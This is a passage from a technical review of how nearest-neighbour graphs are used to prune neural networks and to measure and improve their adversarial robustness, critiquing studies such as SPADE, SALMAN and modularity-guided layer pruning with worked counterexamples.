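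The experiment is still better evidence than a correlation that the graph contains something useful, because the students differed only in what they copied. But this evidence applies to weighted graphs. The student learns from the similarities on the edges as well as the lists of neighbours that mutual kNN compares, because training adjusts a network in small steps and needs a loss that responds to small changes. The extra loss term might also help just by constraining the student, whatever graph it copies. Training another student to copy the graph of a poorly trained teacher would show how much of the gain depends on the teacher's arrangement of the images.

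## Finding redundant channels, layers and neurons

Pruning removes redundant parts of a network, which makes it smaller and faster. Some researchers have used nearest-neighbour graphs to decide what to remove, but a network may still need a part even if it carries the same information as another.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, both with the activations of the six-point example. The next layer adds them up and assigns an input to class B if the sum exceeds 6. The sums are 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11, so the network classifies all six inputs correctly. Although the neurons are exact copies, if we remove one, no sum exceeds 5.5 and the network assigns every input to class A. Doubling the weight of the remaining neuron restores the original sums. Fine-tuning after pruning can find such a fix, so accuracy after fine-tuning measures something different from accuracy straight after removal.

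### Channels that share neighbours

Bonet and colleagues build a separate NNK graph for each channel of a convolutional layer. They say two channels overlap when both give an image some of the same neighbours, and they treat overlap as a sign of redundancy. Earlier work mostly compared the channels' filters, whereas they use the graphs to compare activations on real images.

Their main theorem applies when two channels are joined by putting their activations into one longer list. If image $j$ is an NNK neighbour of image $i$ in both channels, and $j$ is among the candidate neighbours in the joined space, then by the theorem $j$ is also an NNK neighbour of $i$ in the joined space.

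The proof considers a third image $k$ that might exclude $j$. Recall that with a Gaussian kernel, $k$ does not exclude $j$ if

$$
\|x_i-x_j\|^2<\|x_i-x_k\|^2+\|x_k-x_j\|^2 .
$$

A squared distance in the joined space is the sum of the squared distances in the two channels, so if the inequality holds in both channels, adding the two versions gives the inequality in the joined space. Bonet and colleagues make the same argument with a product of kernels, which requires a Gaussian kernel of the same width in both channels. The argument also covers an image $k$ that is not a candidate in one of the channels, because $j$ is closer to $i$ than $k$ is in that channel, so the inequality holds there.

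The theorem would save a great deal of computation. A layer with 16 channels has 65,519 combinations of two or more channels, but 16 graphs would be enough to identify some of the neighbours in every combination.

However, the proof only considers three images at a time. As in the earlier example with three candidates, two images can together exclude $j$ even if neither does so alone, and then the theorem can fail. This happens here, with one neuron per channel and $\sigma=2$:

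| Image | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Weight in channel 1 | Weight in channel 2 | Weight in joined space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $i$ | 0 | 0 | – | – | – |
| $j$ | 1 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| $a$ | 1.2 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| $b$ | −0.1 | 1.2 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.50 |

Image $j$ is a neighbour of $i$ in both channels but not in the joined space, where $a$ and $b$ together account for a similarity of 0.86 between $i$ and $j$, more than the actual 0.78. The theorem is therefore proved only for three images and is a rule of thumb for larger neighbourhoods. Bonet and colleagues did not measure how often it fails in real layers.

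Two images can also be neighbours in the joined space without being neighbours in either channel. Suppose $i$ is at (0, 0), $k$ is at (2, 2) and two other images are at (1, −3) and (−3, 1). In each channel, a different one of these two lies between $i$ and $k$ and excludes $k$. In the joined space, $k$ is the closest of the three to $i$ and becomes its neighbour. Bonet and colleagues prove, again for three points, that this cannot happen if the same image excludes $k$ in both channels.

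### Overlap, depth and dropout

They measured overlap in small CIFAR-10 networks with six convolutional layers of 16 channels each. They trained the networks for 200 epochs with different dropout rates and built the graphs from 1,000 training images. For each image, they counted the neighbours shared by pairs of channels and divided that count by the average number of neighbours per channel.

Overlap was high in the early layers and lowest in the last convolutional layer. This makes sense because early channels are little more than filtered copies of the image, so images with a similar layout are neighbours in many of them. Some of the overlap is due to chance. If two channels each had $m$ neighbours drawn at random from the other 999 images, they would share $m^2/999$ on average. As a fraction of $m$, this is $m/999$, so chance overlap would fall with depth if later channels had fewer neighbours.

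Networks trained with more dropout had less overlap in the layers between the first and the last. Although dropout is used to reduce overfitting, low overlap isn't always a sign of good generalisation, since networks with more overlap in the last convolutional layer had lower test error.

Bonet and colleagues see no contradiction, because the two findings concern different layers, and lower overlap in the middle layers need not affect generalisation. They interpret high overlap in the last layer as a sign of low intrinsic dimension. If the channels all arrange the images in the same way, joining them adds few new directions of variation. This is consistent with Ansuini and colleagues' finding that low dimension is linked to low error.

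Class separation might also explain the result. If a channel groups images by class, a ship's neighbours come from the 99 other ships instead of from all 999 other images. Two such channels would share about ten times as many neighbours by chance, even if they responded to different features of ships. So high overlap in the last layer may only mean that each channel separates the classes well.

The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because the networks differed only in their dropout rate. Test error was high both without dropout, when the networks overfitted, and with too much dropout. Any other property that was highest at a moderate dropout rate would have shown the same correlation with test error.

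Bonet and colleagues left pruning to future work. A few channels accounted for most of the overlap in their most accurate network, which makes those channels obvious candidates for removal. For one image, channels 5 and 13 shared three neighbours, and their other neighbours also tended to show vehicles or light and blue backgrounds. Channel 10 shared no neighbours with them, and its neighbours showed other things. If overlap indicates redundancy, removing channel 13 should do less damage than removing channel 10.

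### Layers where modularity stops rising

Lu and colleagues proposed that a layer is redundant if modularity levels off or falls there. In VGG19, this happens in the last layers, and in a 152-layer ResNet, mostly in the third of four groups of blocks. They removed up to six layers from VGG19 and up to 30 blocks from the ResNet, working from back to front, and fine-tuned each shortened network. Accuracy stayed about the same, and the plateau in the modularity curve shrank as they removed more layers.

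But they fine-tuned the pruned networks with the same settings as the original training, including 150 epochs. The result therefore shows that a shorter network can learn the task about as well, which was already clear from their unpruned networks. On CIFAR-10, VGG16 reached 93.63% accuracy and VGG19 93.36%, while a 50-layer ResNet reached 95.38% and the 152-layer one 95.32%.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, tested how much the weights kept after pruning contribute to a language model's performance. They trained a model with eight billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, removed half of its layers, and trained the rest on 50 billion more. Its average accuracy over eight benchmarks was 64.4%. A model with the same pruned architecture, trained from random weights on the same 50 billion tokens, reached 60.7%, so the kept weights helped. But training from random weights on all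 250 billion tokens gave 66.2%. Good accuracy after long retraining is therefore poor evidence that the removed layers contributed nothing to the original network.

Lu and colleagues made a more informative comparison in VGG11, where modularity rises in most layers. The table shows how much modularity rose in the removed layer and how much accuracy the network lost after fine-tuning.

| Dataset | Rise in modularity | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
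|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.26 | 2.11 |

They call the loss proportional to the rise in modularity, but the loss per unit of modularity varies from 1 to 8 points. On both datasets, removing the layer with the larger rise did cause the larger loss. Four values are too few to show whether modularity predicts the loss better than a layer's size or position does.

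On a ResNet-56, they also compared their method with two earlier ones that train a linear classifier at each layer to see how much the layer helps.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Parameters removed | Computation removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 93.27% | – | – |
| Linear classifiers, earliest method | 93.29% | 42.3% | 34.8% |
| Linear classifiers, later method | 93.39% | not given | 53.4% |
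| Modularity | 93.38% | 43.0% | 60.3% |

The accuracies differ by at most 12 of the 10,000 test images, so the advantage of modularity is that it saves computation and avoids training a classifier for every layer. Without a comparison with removing the same number of blocks at random, we don't know how much the modularity curve contributed.

A flat modularity curve is also an uncertain sign of redundancy, because a layer could replace all of an image's neighbours with other images of the same class without changing modularity. Lu and colleagues measure how different two layers are by the difference in their modularity, so they would miss this change. Doimo and colleagues' neighbourhood overlap would detect it.

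### Convexity and speech models

Graph convexity has served a similar purpose in speech models. Dorszewski and colleagues computed it in seven pretrained models with 12 or 24 transformer layers. They deleted everything after the layer where the convexity of the relevant classes peaked or stopped rising noticeably, then fine-tuned the rest. The table gives average accuracies, with one model excluded from the speaker average.

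| Task | Layers kept | Full model | Pruned model | Running time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 spoken words | 8 of 12, or 15 of 24 | 97.9% | 97.6% | 26% |
| 388 speakers | 2 of 12, or 4 of 24 | 95.8% | 96.9% | 59% |

The omitted model is the large version of HuBERT, which scored only 69.6% on the speaker task when complete and 96.4% when pruned. Fine-tuning the complete model evidently went badly, and a milder form of the same problem could explain why other models also improved when pruned. Dorszewski and colleagues also used higher learning rates for the pruned models, so the improvement may not come from removing layers.

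To test whether convexity can be used to choose the right layer, they also cut the four 12-layer models after every second layer and fine-tuned them to recognise words. Three models did best with eight layers and the fourth with ten. Convexity was highest at layer 10 in three of the models, so choosing the layer with the highest score would have been right for only two of the four. The rule did better because it allowed them to stop where the rise in convexity became small, which is partly a matter of judgement.

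The choice didn't matter much. Keeping only four or six layers still gave 96% to 98% accuracy, and keeping no transformer layers gave 70% to 80%. A fixed rule of keeping two thirds of the layers would have done as well for words. The much earlier cut for speakers is more impressive, but they did not try other cuts for that task.

In *How Redundant Is the Transformer Stack in Speech Representation Models?*, Dorszewski, Jacobsen and colleagues (2024) ran a stricter test with no retraining. They deleted layers one at a time from four models that had already learned the word task. One method removed the layers whose input and output shared the most nearest neighbours, measured by mutual kNN with $k=8$. Another removed those whose input and output had the highest cosine similarity. Both could remove 25% to 42% of the layers while keeping 95% of the original accuracy. Removing layers in order from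 the front, starting with the second, did almost as well.

In all four models, the layers formed two blocks, with similar representations within each block. Accuracy collapsed once either block was removed, and in one model it collapsed before a whole block was gone. The later block consisted of the last four or five layers, roughly the ones that convexity-guided pruning removes from a 12-layer model. Evidently, a model can perform a task without these layers if they are removed before it learns the task, but not if they are removed afterwards.

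Retraining can even make up for the loss of every transformer layer. Dorszewski, Jacobsen and colleagues replaced them all with one or two small trained layers, and most models kept more than 95% of their accuracy. On a task this easy, good accuracy after retraining is very weak evidence that the removed layers were well chosen.

### Layers of language models

*Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models* (Gardinazzi, Viswanathan et al., 2024) builds a kNN graph with $k=4$ at every layer of a language model. Each node is the last token of one of 500 prompts. The paper then tracks holes in these graphs. A hole is a ring of edges that triangles do not fill, such as four points joined in a square with no diagonals. The six-point graph has no holes because both of its rings are triangles.

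For each layer, they computed the average share of holes that persist between it and other layers, giving nearby layers more weight. A high share means the prompts keep their relative positions. They removed the layers whose share was within 10% of the maximum, and compared the result with that of removing the same number of layers chosen by cosine similarity. Neither method needs class labels, unlike modularity and convexity.

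Without retraining, the graph method did better in five of eleven comparisons, equally well in three and worse in three. On MMLU, Mistral 7B's accuracy fell from 62.4% to 53.2% with the graph method and to 38.2% with cosine similarity. Llama 2's accuracy fell from 45.7% to 37.4% with the graph method but only to 44.0% with cosine similarity. In most cases, removing the layers that either method chose clearly hurt performance.

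At least one other rule for choosing which layers to remove is harder to beat than cosine similarity. *Reassessing Layer Pruning in LLMs* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), which shares three of its nine authors with the modularity study, compares various rules by removing a quarter of the layers from four language models and briefly fine-tuning what remains. The table gives the average accuracy over eight benchmarks, in per cent.

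| Layers removed | Vicuna-7B | Qwen1.5-7B | Gemma2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 59.7 | 58.9 | 63.0 |
| Last layers | 49.1 | 50.4 | 50.3 | 52.7 |
| Random layers | 29.3 | 29.5 | 46.4 | 31.1 |
| Layers with the most similar input and output | 39.3 | 41.9 | 49.5 | 40.8 |
| Layers with the smallest estimated effect on the loss | 29.6 | 48.7 | 50.7 | 48.0 |

Lu, Cheng and colleagues found that removing the last layers gave the best result on three models and nearly the best on the fourth. They did not test any graph statistic, but their result provides a baseline for the ones above. In VGG19, the modularity curve led to this same cut, and convexity-guided pruning always removes layers from the end, using convexity only to decide how many to keep. To show that a graph statistic helps, researchers would have to compare pruning guided by it with removing the same number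 of layers from the end.

*Topology-Aware Layer Pruning for Large Vision-Language Models* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method of Gardinazzi and colleagues to models that process images or video as well as text. At 50% pruning, they report that the image model LLaVA-NeXT kept 91.6% of its performance, compared with 90.9% for the best rival method, 86.0% for uniform pruning and 19.0% for removing the smallest weights. But the 91.6% doesn't match their benchmark scores. Dividing each score by the full model's score and averaging the results gives the reported 90.9% for the rival, but 94.7% for their method. This unexplained difference makes the size of the advantage uncertain.

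### Graphs of neurons before and after activation

Wang (2026), in *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks*, looks for individual redundant neurons using graphs whose nodes are neurons instead of inputs. Wang treats a neuron as redundant if its relationships with other neurons hardly change when the layer applies its activation function.

Wang runs a set of inputs through the network and records each neuron's weighted sums before the activation function and its outputs afterwards. He rescales each list of values to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that the comparison depends on the pattern of activity and not its size. He then joins each neuron to its $k$ nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance, with Gaussian weights on the edges. This gives one graph of the neurons before activation and one after, with Laplacians $L_{\text{in}}$ and $L_{\text{out}}$.

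A graph signal $x$ now assigns a value to each neuron. Wang looks for signals that vary a lot along the edges of the first graph but little along those of the second, which means that the ratio

$$
R(x)=\frac{x^\top L_{\text{in}}\,x}{x^\top L_{\text{out}}\,x}
$$

is large. The signals with the largest ratios solve the generalised eigenvalue problem $L_{\text{in}}v=\lambda L_{\text{out}}v$, a technique Wang takes from work on robustness. An edge of the first graph gets the score

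$$
S(i,j)=\sum_{r=1}^{s}\lambda_r\,\bigl(v_r(i)-v_r(j)\bigr)^2
$$

over the top $s$ solutions, and a neuron's score is the average over its edges. High scores go to neurons that were close to each other before activation but have drifted apart afterwards.

For example, suppose that before activation, six neurons form the graph from the six-point example, with a weight of 1 on every edge. After activation, only the weight of edge 3-4 changes, dropping to 0.1. The signal that is 1 on neurons 1 to 3 and −1 on neurons 4 to 6 varies only along this edge. Its variation is 4 before activation and 0.4 afterwards, so the ratio is 10, the largest of any signal. If we use only this signal, scaled to length 1, neurons 3 and 4 each score 2.2 and the other four score 0, so Wang's method would remove those four first.

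If edge 3-4 disappeared completely, the ratio would be infinite. Wang proposes solving the problem with a pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that $L_{\text{out}}$ lacks. This leaves out the direction with the infinite ratio, and the largest remaining ratio is only 1.4. A complete break between two groups of neurons can therefore produce a smaller maximum ratio than a partial one.

A more basic problem is that the score may also not measure redundancy. If every neuron in a layer with ReLU is positive on all the inputs, ReLU changes nothing and the two graphs are identical. All ratios are then 1, so every neuron gets the same score, although the network may need some of them much more than others. The score also doesn't account for how later layers use a neuron. Experiments can test whether it identifies removable neurons in practice.

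### Testing the neuron score

The most direct test used LeNet-5, a small convolutional network trained on handwritten digits. Wang sorted the neurons and channels of each main layer into low, middle and high scores, temporarily removed small groups, and measured the loss of accuracy without fine-tuning. Removing a high-scoring group reduced accuracy by an average of 0.719 percentage points more than removing a low-scoring one, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance ($p=3.7\times10^{-13}$).

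This is evidence that the score is related to the damage from removal, and it doesn't depend on retraining. However, Wang did not compare the score with simpler ones. High-scoring neurons might also have larger weights or stronger activations, in which case ranking neurons by those could predict the damage just as well. Wang argues that redundancy is not just small weights or weak activations, but the experiment doesn't test this. A better experiment would remove high- and low-scoring groups with matched weights and activations and compare the damage.

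The larger experiments pruned in several rounds, recomputing the scores each time, and then fine-tuned once at the end. In the small networks, pruning removed about half of the parameters, and accuracy usually rose. LeNet-5 went from 93.3% to 94.1% on digits, and AlexNet from 68.6% to 71.7% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy probably rose because the pruned networks had more training. LeNet-5 trained for one epoch before pruning and one after, and AlexNet for five before and five after. Training the full networks for the same extra epochs would show how pruning itself affected accuracy.

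The transformers lost accuracy in most cases. In BERT-base, Wang removed 40% of the attention heads and feed-forward neurons, about a quarter of all parameters. He pruned the two larger models at three levels, and the table gives results for the mildest and the strongest. SST-2 is a sentiment task with two possible answers.

| Model | Task | Parameters removed | Before | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
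| BERT-base | QNLI (accuracy) | 25% | 77.1% | 77.9% |
| BERT-base | MNLI (accuracy) | 25% | 63.7% | 60.9% |
| BERT-base | CoLA (correlation) | 25% | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | SST-2 (accuracy) | 17% | 93.0% | 90.5% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | SST-2 (accuracy) | 53% | 93.0% | 87.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | SST-2 (accuracy) | 14% | 91.9% | 89.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | SST-2 (accuracy) | 44% | 91.9% | 82.3% |

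None of these experiments includes random pruning or pruning by weight size as a baseline, so we can't tell whether 87.7% is good for a TinyLlama that has lost half its parameters, or whether fine-tuning would have restored as much whichever neurons were removed.

Other pruning studies show how to fill this gap. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) compared choosing neurons by their activations with choosing them at random, using two random seeds. In language models trained for a single task, choosing by activations preserved more performance at every level of pruning. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) adds two checks for methods that remove single weights. One shuffles the selection within each layer, keeping the number of weights removed from each layer the same, and the other keeps the lowest-scoring weights instead of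 the highest. If accuracy after training is the same as with the original selection, the score mattered only for deciding how many weights to remove from each layer. Wang's comparison of high- and low-scoring groups resembles the second check, but it covers only small groups in LeNet-5.

Recomputing the scores between rounds, as Wang does, has some independent support. Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, ranked the attention heads and feed-forward channels of Llama models by importance before and after pruning. For the heads and channels that remained, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.95 to 0.98 after 10% pruning, but only 0.69 to 0.77 after 50%. Scores from the original network therefore become less accurate as pruning proceeds. But Lu, Cheng and colleagues found no benefit in pruning whole layers step by step.

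Salim and colleagues also found that pruning damages some abilities much earlier than others. At 30% pruning without fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B's score on an instruction-following test had dropped from 0.74 to 0.41, while its scores on knowledge and reasoning declined more gradually. Wang fine-tuned TinyLlama and Qwen on sentiment classification and tested them only on that, so his results would not show whether the pruned models had lost the ability to follow other instructions.

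## Measuring and improving robustness

Wang took the eigenvalue method behind the neuron scores from work on robustness, where it compares inputs with outputs. A network is fragile where it maps nearby inputs to outputs that are far apart, because a small change to such an input can then change the output a lot. Graphs can help find these inputs, and some researchers have used them to train networks that stretch distances less.

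### Distances before and after the network

Cheng, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *SPADE*, score a network's fragility in five steps:

1. Run a set of inputs through the network and record its outputs, just before it converts them to probabilities.
2. Build an unweighted kNN graph of the raw inputs and another of the outputs, with $k$ large enough that both graphs are connected.
3. Compute the two Laplacians, $L_X$ for the inputs and $L_Y$ for the outputs.
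4. Find the largest eigenvalue of $L_Y^+L_X$, where $L_Y^+$ is the pseudoinverse of $L_Y$. This is the network's SPADE score, and a higher score is supposed to mean a more fragile network.
5. Use the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues to score each input.

The method needs no access to the network's weights. It measures distance on a graph by effective resistance: treat every edge as a one-ohm resistor, and the distance between two nodes is the electrical resistance between them. Two nodes are close if many short paths connect them. The distortion of a pair of inputs is its distance on the output graph divided by its distance on the input graph,

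$$
\gamma(p,q)=\frac{d_Y(p,q)}{d_X(p,q)} .
$$

Suppose six inputs are evenly spaced around a circle in the order 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6, so that classes A and B alternate. With $k=2$, the input graph is a ring. The network separates the classes and places the outputs at the positions of the six-point example. Inputs 1 and 6 are neighbours on the ring, and the resistance between them is 5/6 (one edge in parallel with five). On the output graph, current between them must cross a triangle, the bridge and another triangle, so the resistance is 2/3 + 1 + 2/3 = 7/3. The distortion is (7/3)/(5/6) = 2.8, and no pair has a larger one.

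### Why the eigenvalue bounds the distortion

Let $e_{pq}$ be the list with 1 at node $p$, −1 at node $q$ and 0 elsewhere. The effective resistance between $p$ and $q$ is $e_{pq}^\top L^+ e_{pq}$, so the largest distortion is the maximum of a ratio over all such lists. The entries of each list add up to 0. If we allow every non-zero list $v$ whose entries add up to 0, the maximum can only rise:

$$
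\gamma_{\max}=\max_{p\neq q}\frac{e_{pq}^\top L_Y^+\,e_{pq}}{e_{pq}^\top L_X^+\,e_{pq}}
\;\le\;\max_{v}\frac{v^\top L_Y^+\,v}{v^\top L_X^+\,v}=\lambda_{\max}(L_Y^+L_X).
$$

The last step follows because the ratio's gradient is zero at the vector $v$ where the ratio reaches its maximum $\lambda$, which gives $L_Y^+v=\lambda L_X^+v$. Multiplying by $L_X$ gives $L_XL_Y^+v=\lambda v$, so $\lambda$ is an eigenvalue of $L_XL_Y^+$. $L_Y^+L_X$ has the same non-zero eigenvalues.

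The bound replaces a search over all pairs with one eigenvalue computation, but it can be loose. In the example, the eigenvalue is 8.8, about three times the largest distortion.

The same eigenvalue is the maximum of Wang's ratio, here $s^\top L_Xs/s^\top L_Ys$, over graph signals. If the signal is membership of class A, the ratio is 6, because six edges join the classes on the input graph and one does on the output graph. In general, the SPADE score is at least the label variation of the input graph divided by that of the output graph. A network that separates classes that were mixed at the input must therefore have a high score, however it separates them.

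Cheng and colleagues score each input with the formula that Wang later applied to neurons. It scores every edge of the input graph, then averages the scores of the edges at each input. With only the leading eigenvector, inputs 1, 2, 5 and 6 in the example score about 30% higher than 3 and 4. Yet 3 and 4 need the smallest change in output to be misclassified, because their outputs are closest to the other class. Robustness depends on both stretching and distance to the decision boundary, but the score measures only stretching.

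### Testing SPADE

Cheng and colleagues tested the score on networks with different amounts of adversarial training, in which a network trains on images that an attack has altered. The maximum size of the alterations determines how robust the network becomes. The table gives the SPADE scores for CIFAR-10.

| Limit in training | $k=10$ | $k=20$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 432 | 344 |
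| 0.25 | 256 | 195 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 160 |
| 1 | 171 | 128 |
| 2 | 79 | 61 |

On handwritten digits, the score fell from 42 to 33 with $k=10$. The order was right in every case except on the digits with $k$ below 10. The networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the highest limits had no score because their output graphs were not connected.

Class separation could explain part of this. Adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on unaltered images, and a network that separates the classes less well can have a lower score for that reason alone. Comparing networks with equal accuracy but different robustness would be a better test.

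Another experiment suggests that the SPADE score can fall even when the worst stretching doesn't. On the digits with $k=20$, the endpoints of the 100 highest-scoring input edges were an average of 5.1 steps apart on the ordinary network's output graph. For the most robust network, the average was 6.4, although its SPADE score was lower. These distances are shortest paths rather than resistances, so they don't contradict the theorem, but they cast doubt on what a lower score means.

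The clearest problem appears with corrupted images. Four networks trained with AugMix, a technique that makes networks more robust to corruption, had lower scores than ordinary networks on clean images but higher scores on corrupted ones. For one architecture, the score on corrupted images was 294 with AugMix and 52 without. The score's relation to label variation may explain this, since an ordinary network can score low on corrupted images because it is failing to separate their classes.

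Scores for individual inputs also gave mixed results. Cheng and colleagues compared the ten highest-scoring images with ten random ones using CLEVER, which estimates the smallest change that could fool a network. The high-scoring images should need smaller changes. With $k=10$, this held for four of five digit networks but only one of three CIFAR-10 networks. In the other two, the high-scoring images needed changes about three times as large as the random ones did. With only ten images in each group, chance may have affected these results in both directions.

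A more practical experiment used the scores to decide which images to attack harder during adversarial training. The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps that increase the loss while keeping the total change to the image within a limit. On the digits, accuracy under the strongest attack was 88.5% with limits chosen by SPADE, 83.1% with limits chosen at random and 70.2% with the higher limit for every image. On CIFAR-10, it was 53.6% with SPADE and 51.8% with random limits.

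The random baseline isn't quite a fair comparison. The SPADE version gave the higher limit to 45,000 images (75% of the digit training set and 90% of CIFAR-10), while the random baseline presumably gave it to about half. On CIFAR-10, the SPADE version also skipped the attack on images that the network already misclassified. A random baseline with the same proportions and the same exception would show how much the scores contributed.

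A more basic limitation is that SPADE never runs the network on an altered image. Two networks with the same outputs on the sampled images get the same score, even if one network's outputs change erratically between those images, where an attacker looks for adversarial examples.

### Extension to language models

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SALMAN*, adapt the method to language models. Small changes to a text are hard to compare as strings of tokens, so they combine the attention outputs for each text into one vector, at the first layer and at the last. They build a kNN graph from each set of vectors, remove edges that matter little for resistance, and score a text by

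$$
\frac{1}{|\mathcal N(p)|}\sum_{q\in\mathcal N(p)}\bigl(\gamma(p,q)^3+\gamma(p,q)^{-3}\bigr),
$$

where $\mathcal N(p)$ is the set of its neighbours. Each term is lowest when the distance is unchanged, so a text scores high if the model stretches its distances or collapses them.

They then made small edits to the 1% of texts with the highest scores and the 1% with the lowest, and measured the cosine similarity between the representations before and after. On movie-review sentences, the similarity in BERT was 0.871 for the high-scoring texts and 0.991 for the low-scoring ones. In Llama 2 7B, it was 0.916 and 0.987. The score was computed without these edits, so it predicted their effect. In GPT-2, two simpler rankings separated the texts less well. One used the size of the representation and the other used the model's sensitivity to small changes. The high-scoring texts may still have produced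 few wrong answers, because a representation can shift without making the model's answer wrong.

Cheng, Wu and colleagues also report that attacks designed to make a model produce harmful content succeeded more often on the highest-scoring requests than on randomly chosen ones. They chose the top 1% of 520 requests, or about five, so one request could change the success rate by 20 percentage points.

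Giving high-scoring texts more weight in fine-tuning modestly improved robustness. Adding this weighting to an existing method for robust fine-tuning raised accuracy on AdvGLUE, a benchmark of texts altered to fool language models, from 37.7% to 41.2% on sentiment and by 3.8 and 5.3 points on two other tasks. Accuracy on ordinary texts did not fall. All three tasks have two possible answers, so the model still did worse than random guessing. A comparison with weighting texts by their loss would show whether the graph provides information beyond which texts are hard to classify.

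*Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses* (2025) uses SPADE's edge score to decide which edges to remove from the input graphs of graph neural networks.

### Modularity of attacked images

Graph statistics can also describe how an attack changes a network's activations. Lu and colleagues attacked a VGG16 and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with six methods, all of which fooled the networks every time. They built graphs from 500 attacked images, with $k=3$, and tracked modularity across the layers. Modularity peaked at a lower value than it did for normal images. They interpret this as a sign that attacks blur the distinctions between classes.

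The lower peak is expected, because modularity depends on the true classes and the networks misclassified every attacked image. Images of one class that are assigned to several wrong classes are unlikely to remain neighbours. Recomputing modularity with the networks' predicted classes would be more informative, because it would show whether the attacked images lie firmly inside the wrong classes (high modularity) or between classes (low modularity).

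### Penalising changes in label variation

Lassance and colleagues tried to make networks more robust by controlling distances during training. In their 2021 definition, a network $f$ is robust around an input $x$ if

$$
\|f(x+\epsilon)-f(x)\|\le\alpha\|\epsilon\|
\qquad\text{whenever}\qquad \|\epsilon\|<r .
$$

The network may stretch small changes by at most a factor of $\alpha$, but changes larger than $r$ are exempt, since a classifier has to separate some inputs. To encourage this property, they add a penalty to the training loss:

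$$
\mathcal L_{\text{reg}}=\sum_\ell\bigl|\sigma^{\ell+1}-\sigma^{\ell}\bigr| ,
$$

where $\sigma^\ell$ is the label variation of the graph at layer $\ell$. Their reasoning is that a sudden drop in label variation means that a layer has abruptly pulled the classes apart, so small differences between inputs near the boundary become large.

The formula doesn't quite match this reasoning. If label variation falls from 10 to 2 over four layers, the penalty is 8 whether it falls by 2 at each layer or by 8 at the last one. As long as label variation never rises, the penalty depends only on the total drop. The penalty discourages a large total change and any rises and falls on the way. Squaring the differences would favour gradual change.

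Lassance and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without the penalty. They also tested Parseval training, an earlier method that limits how much each layer can increase the distance between any two of its inputs. Relative corruption error is how much a network's error rises from clean images to images damaged by, for example, noise, blur or fog, scaled so that the ordinary network scores 100.

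| Training | Clean error | Error under attack | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.1% | 66.3% | 100 |
| Parseval | 10.3% | 55.0% | 104.4 |
| Penalty on label variation | 13.2% | 49.5% | 97.6 |

The penalty prevented about a quarter of the errors under attack but raised error on clean images by two percentage points. Its effect on error for corrupted images was small on average but varied by type of corruption. In the 2021 paper, average error on corrupted images was 31% with the penalty and 32% without. Error under Gaussian noise fell from 48% to 39%, but error under changes in contrast rose from 31% to 41%. Lassance and colleagues explain that contrast changes, fog and one kind of noise move images too far for a penalty aimed at small changes to help.

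### How strong the attack was

The attack in the table was the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel once, by the same small amount, in the direction that increases the loss. This is a weak attack by later standards, because repeating the step usually finds much more damaging changes. Lassance and colleagues acknowledge this and also tested projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the step, using 20 steps. Both networks then failed almost completely, with accuracy of 5.2% with the penalty and 1.2% without.

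Adding the penalty to adversarial training with PGD raised accuracy under attack from 32.8% to 33.7%, with almost no change in clean accuracy. Most of the protection in that combination comes from adversarial training, but the penalty made training take 1.7 times as long, compared with 7.8 times for PGD training.

A defence can also seem to work because it makes gradients less useful to the attacker, even though the network is just as easy to fool. To check for this, they computed single-step attacks on the ordinary network and applied them to the others. Accuracy was 69.7% with the penalty and 57.8% with Parseval training. This suggests that hidden gradients are not the whole explanation, although single-step attacks transferred from another network are weak too.

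### Whether the graph caused the gain

Some networks were trained with the penalty and others without it, so the comparison shows that the penalty had an effect, not just a correlation. Lassance and colleagues also added random noise to 1,000 training images and found that, over larger radii, the penalised network stretched distances less than the others. This supports their explanation, but random noise rarely points in the direction an attacker would choose.

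It is less clear whether the method needed a neighbourhood graph. In the 2018 preprint, the best value of $k$ was the batch size of 100, so every image had an edge to every other image in the batch. The 2021 version does not select neighbours. Without this selection, label variation is the total similarity between images of different classes. In practice, both versions use the square of the Laplacian, which gives extra weight to images that are similar to many images of other classes. Penalising changes in the similarity of randomly chosen pairs would show whether the class labels matter or whether any constraint on distances would be enough.

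### Label variation as the training loss

Bontonou, Lassance and colleagues (2019), in *Introducing Graph Smoothness Loss for Training Deep Learning Architectures*, replace the usual cross-entropy loss with label variation at the output. An edge between two images has the weight $\exp(-\alpha\|f(x)-f(y)\|)$, so training pushes different classes apart but doesn't force a class into a single cluster. They scale every output to length 1, because otherwise the network could lower the loss by spreading all the images far apart.

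The network no longer gives a score for each class, so a separate classifier, such as a vote among nearest neighbours, has to assign the labels. On CIFAR-10, clean error was 5.63%, compared with 5.06% for cross-entropy. Relative corruption error was 90.3 and plain corruption error was 95.3, on scales where cross-entropy is 100. The relative measure counts only the increase over clean error, which favours a network with higher clean error. Plain corruption error doesn't have this bias, and it shows about half as much improvement.

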